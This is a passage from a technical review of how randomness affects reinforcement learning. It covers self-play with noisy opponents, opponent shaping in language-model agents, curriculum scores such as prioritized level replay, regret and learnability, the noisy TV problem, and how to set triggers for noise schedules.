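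A second experiment varied the opponent's slip rate in training, which is the rate at which its chosen action was replaced with a random one. The opponent was a copy of the agent, updated every 50,000 steps. Each trained agent then fought 1,000 duels against an agent trained without self-play. Agents trained with slip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 won 726, 753 and 758 duels and lost about 100 each. The agent trained with a slip rate of 0.9 won only 574 and lost 309. Moderate randomness in the training opponent thus did no visible harm, but the agent learned much less from an almost completely random one. Tasbas and colleagues suggest raising the observation noise gradually in future work.

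### Language models that exploit or reveal habits

Researchers have begun to study the same questions with language models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize strategies such as tit-for-tat from simulated games, some with 5% noise. They then applied the best classifier to games played by language models and found that the strategies it identified varied with the model and the language of the prompt.

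Such a classifier has the same limit as clean training. It cannot tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation if both players cooperate in all ten rounds. An accidental defection by the other player would distinguish them, because only tit-for-tat retaliates. Noise can therefore help an observer identify a strategy, even though it makes each move less reliable evidence.

The methods described so far mostly look for habits in an opponent's moves, but an agent can also exploit the way its opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to do this. The opponent, a copy of the same model, updated its policy after every 20-round episode and treated the other player as a fixed part of the environment. The exploiting model, or *shaper*, updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded moves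 that influenced what the opponent learned.

When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. The shaper averaged 3.96 points, while its opponent averaged 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

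In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The shaper earned 0.99 per round in this game and its opponent earned −0.99. The opponent could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by ignoring what it had learned and choosing heads or tails at random. The experiments did not deliberately add slips, so they don't show whether noise would disrupt this kind of exploitation.

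## When an automatic curriculum mistakes randomness for something to learn

Some automatic curricula choose from thousands of training conditions, or *levels*, such as maze layouts or opponents with different habits. They give each level a score that estimates how much the agent could still learn there, then train the agent mostly on levels with high scores. Most scores measure how surprising or inconsistent the results are. Surprises become rare in a predictable level as the agent improves, but a random opponent keeps producing them no matter how long the agent trains.

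### Prediction error and the noisy TV

One of the oldest scores is the error in the agent's own predictions. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used it as a reward for exploring:

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the agent's observation, a is its action, and φ(x′) is a compressed description of what it observes next. p is the probability the agent's model gave to that outcome, so unlikely outcomes earn more reward. Trained on this reward alone, the better of two versions outscored a random player in 75% of 48 Atari games.

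Even a perfect model cannot predict a random observation, and its average reward then equals the entropy of the outcome. In the running example, the entropy of the opponent's move is 0 without noise, 0.64 at ε = 0.3 and 1.10 at ε = 1. An agent that chose opponents to maximize this reward would end up playing the one at ε = 1, which it cannot exploit.

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end to demonstrate it. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after much longer training. This is now called the *noisy TV problem*, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy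 TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

### Value error and estimated regret

A curriculum can also look for levels where the agent misjudges its return. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR), score a level by

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |, with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

The inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, which has T steps. δₖ measures how much better or worse step k turned out than the agent expected, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later steps get. In a one-round game, the score is |r − V|.

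PLR ranks the levels by score and replays the top ones most often, with some extra weight on levels it has not used for a while. The idea is that an agent's results change most on levels at the limit of its ability, so its expectations are often wrong there. PLR improved performance on new levels in 10 of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. Jiang and colleagues note that a level's score should fall as the agent revisits it, but random results violate this condition.

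Suppose the agent can train against a noiseless cycler or a purely random opponent. It plays the right reply to the cycler with probability q, splits the rest evenly between the other two moves, and knows its average return against each opponent. Its value error is then 3q(1 − q) against the cycler and 2/3 against the random opponent. Both errors are 2/3 at the start, when q = 1/3. The error against the cycler rises to 0.75 at q = 1/2, then falls below 2/3 once q exceeds 2/3. From then on, PLR would rank the random opponent first, although the agent still gets up to a third of its moves against the cycler wrong.

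In a later version of PLR, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, warn that the original score can favor high-variance policies. They propose to use *regret* instead, the best possible average return on a level minus the agent's own. This is the right idea for a random opponent, against which every policy has zero regret. But the best possible return is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate regret. One estimate, positive value loss, counts only results that were better than expected. The other, MaxMC, uses the highest return so far on that level:

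(1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

After a single win against the random opponent, R_max is 1 and V is 0, so MaxMC's regret estimate is 1. This is an extreme case of maximization bias, because the estimate is based on the luckiest result so far.

Even exactly calculated regret can mislead if it compares the agent with a player who knows more. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes this as *regret stagnation*, in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret from falling further. In the running example at ε = 0.3, an agent that sees only the opponent's last actual move stays at least 0.21 points per round behind one that knows the opponent's place in the cycle, however long it trains.

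### Success variance

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether regret estimates pick useful levels. They used a simulated robot that steers around obstacles toward a goal, and 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. They compared each estimate with *learnability*, which they define as

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The factor p reflects how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p how much it could improve. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

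MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly. The levels that PLR and a related method, ACCEL, stored for training had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. The agents already succeeded on these levels 84 to 97% of the time. The robot's world was deterministic, so random events did not cause these results. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the scores are noisy because the agent, which sees little of its surroundings, estimates values poorly.

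Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p). The selected levels averaged 0.22. To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues ran each one ten times on 10,000 solvable levels, then reran it on the levels where it had done worst, since it had probably done badly on some of them by chance. The methods performed about equally over all levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst ones. A version of the method that used nearly exact regret did about as well, so the problem seems to be the estimates of regret and not regret itself. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted p(1 − p) because of these findings.

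Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic games with two outcomes. This limit matters because an opponent that made every game a coin flip would keep the agent's win rate p at 0.5, and the score p(1 − p) at its maximum of 0.25, whatever the agent did. A learnable level has this score only while the agent wins half its games. In the robot experiment, the program tried 5,000 levels at a time and kept 100. If 2% of the candidates had been coin flips, they could have taken most of those places.

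The table shows the scores in the running example for an agent that has nothing left to learn. It always plays the best reply and knows its average return. Each game is one round, and only a win counts as success. The true regret is 0 in every row.

| Slip rate ε | Prediction error | Value error (PLR) | MaxMC | Success variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
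| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A correction would have to separate the variance that comes from the agent's choices from the variance that comes from the opponent's draws:

var(r) = var(E[r | a]) + E[var(r | a)]

The first term measures how much the average reward differs between the agent's moves a, and the second how much the reward varies when the agent repeats the same move. The agent can learn only from the first. If the agent plays all three moves equally often, the total variance is 2/3 at every slip rate ε. The first term makes up (1 − ε)² of this total, which is 49% at ε = 0.3, 16% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.9.

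To estimate the two parts, the program has to repeat the same choice against fresh draws. *p1* (2026) uses a similar method to train a language model to write system prompts, the standing instructions for a model. It measures how much the reward varies between responses to the same system prompt and subtracts this from the total variance. Most of the variance came from differences between system prompts on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but from randomness in the responses on AIME, a mathematics competition. When training used single AIME problems, the reward improved more on problems with more variance between system prompts.

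### Choosing tasks for language models

In group-relative training, the agent already attempts each task several times, so calculating the variance of the rewards takes almost no extra computation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that use this variance to choose tasks or to decide how many attempts each task gets.

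*LearnAlign* (2025) justifies p(1 − p) by citing analyses in which the variance of the reward sets a minimum distance between the current model and the best one. This minimum cannot hold when chance decides the reward. In the coin-flip game, the variance is 0.25 even though every policy is already optimal.

Some researchers state this limit themselves. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, train language models to revise their own answers and keep the starting points with the highest variance within a group. All their tasks are deterministic, and they leave random environments to future work. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports how often its tasks for language-model agents produce mixed results, but does not treat this as evidence that the tasks are useful for training.

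*RAGEN-2* (2026) tested this directly by training language-model agents on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a slippery grid, and varying the randomness of the moves from 0 to 100%. Training only on tasks with high reward variance clearly helped up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80 to 100%. The paper also proves that the useful part of the gradient can be no larger than the square root of the reward variance. The signal is therefore always weak when variance is low, but it can also be weak when variance is high.

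The FrozenLake test may understate the danger. It appears to use the same level of randomness for all tasks in a run, so at worst the scores become useless for choosing between them. In a pool that mixes clean and noisy opponents, the score would favor the noisy ones.

Errors in grading have a similar effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a grader that fails correct answers and passes incorrect ones with the same probability δ. In this analysis, tasks with a true success rate of 50% remain the best for learning, but the speed of learning falls to zero as δ approaches 0.5. The measured success rate on every task also approaches 50%. At δ = 0.4, a task the model always solves has a measured success rate of 60% and a variance of 0.24, so it looks nearly ideal for learning.

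More attempts do not solve this problem. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a task generator by rewarding it when the agent's success rate is close to a target. The paper proves that with enough attempts, this reward almost always ranks tasks correctly by their distance from the target. If the target is 50%, a task decided by a coin flip is exactly on target, so more attempts only make the reward more likely to rank it highest.

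*Goldilocks RL* (2026) addresses a different error. If a predictor cannot tell very easy tasks from very hard ones, it can predict a 50% success rate for all of them, even though none has mixed results. The method therefore directly predicts how much results vary within a group of attempts at the same task. This would distinguish a coin-flip opponent from a mixture of unbeatable and very weak opponents, but it would still rate the coin-flip opponent highly, because 99% of groups of eight coin flips contain both wins and losses.

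### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids the basic mistake by measuring improvement. The simplest version is

progress = recent win rate − earlier win rate

Learning progress averages zero for a coin flip, for a level the agent has mastered and for one that is still far too hard. Rewarding progress, measured as the decrease in prediction error over time, was also the first proposed solution to the noisy TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to this idea and rewards the agent when its predictions improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching a random television channel. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies a similar correction when choosing past experiences for further training. It prioritizes errors that more training could reduce, instead of all large errors.

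The difficulty is in measuring progress. Suppose the program compares the last 20 games with the 20 before them. Against a coin-flip opponent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16

so an apparent gain or loss of 16 points is quite normal. If the agent is really gaining 10 points against another opponent and wins about half of those games, that opponent will still score lower than a given coin-flip opponent about a third of the time. With ten coin-flip opponents in the pool, the highest of their scores averages about 0.24. A program that takes absolute values, in order to notice forgetting as well, gives each coin flip an average score of 0.13 instead of zero.

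Each of the two win rates needs 200 games for the standard error to be half of a true 10-point gain, and 800 games for a 5-point gain. By then the agent may have finished learning, so a larger sample makes the score more reliable but also more out of date.

### How a curriculum changes what the agent expects from chance

A curriculum can also do harm by changing how often chance events happen in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. In the paper's first experiment, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points if correct, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always eating the banana is therefore better, averaging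 3.0 points instead of 2.1.

A regret-based curriculum changes these odds. An agent that always eats the banana has no regret when the banana is correct and a regret of 3 when the apple is, so the curriculum shows it more levels where the apple is correct. Once the agent switches to apples, the banana levels have the higher regret. Jiang and colleagues found that the version of PLR with estimated regret kept switching which fruit was correct more often, and its agents scored lowest. Agents that trained on random levels scored only about 1 point, because many never learned to cross the rooms. The best agents trained with a curriculum that chose the rooms, while the program drew the correct fruit at the true odds.

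The second experiment was a car race with invisible patches of ice. The curriculum needs some control over the ice, because the agent must practice driving on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second simulator, in a method they call SAMPLR. At each step, this simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then redraws the ice according to the true odds and what the agent has experienced so far. The agent learns from what its action does in the second simulator, while the first simulator continues on the track the curriculum chose.

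The table shows the average scores on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs. Under the true odds, ice covers about one section of track in sixteen.

| Training | True odds | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 |
| PLR | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 |
| PLR, ice at the true odds | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 |

PLR showed the agent too little ice, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and therefore larger regrets. Jiang and colleagues had expected a curriculum to show too much ice and make the agent overcautious.

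SAMPLR requires the true odds and a simulator that can return to any state. A developer who writes a noisy opponent usually has both. The curriculum could then use a high slip rate to reach unusual positions, while the agent learns from replies drawn at the final test's slip rate.

This would not matter in the running example, but it would in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, where two defections in a row are much stronger evidence of a changed strategy if flips are rare. An agent whose curriculum contains too few flips will therefore retaliate too soon. Jiang and colleagues prove that such a shift is harmless if the agent can work out the hidden conditions from the play so far and training covers all the conditions in the test, so an agent that knows the flip rate would be safe.

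### Setting the trigger for a noise schedule

A noise schedule should compare the agent's average score with the best average possible at the current slip rate. The difference is the true regret, which is zero for a perfect agent however noisy the opponent is. If the best average is unknown, the developer can estimate it by training a separate agent for a long time at a few fixed noise levels. The gap between clean and noisy performance, which NoisyAgent uses as its trigger, needs a similar correction.

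The trigger for changing the difficulty also needs enough games to distinguish skill from luck. *MAESTRO* (2025), in which a language model generates the curriculum, adjusts the difficulty according to the average return over the last five episodes. It raises the difficulty only after two successful checks and lowers it after one failure. Suppose a schedule for a noisy opponent required four wins in the last five games. An agent that wins half its games would pass 19% of these checks by luck. If the program checks after every game, requiring two passes in a row lowers this only to 12.5%, because the two checks share four games. If each check used a separate set of five games, the rate would fall to 3.5%.

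The program needs 400 games to measure a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points. It needs far fewer if it can correct the results for luck, as AIVAT does in poker.

A developer can also check a score before relying on it by adding an opponent that the agent can learn nothing from. If the curriculum keeps choosing that opponent, the score is measuring noise. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this test. It records which tasks each score selects from groups of image-labeling tasks with 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% irreducible noise.
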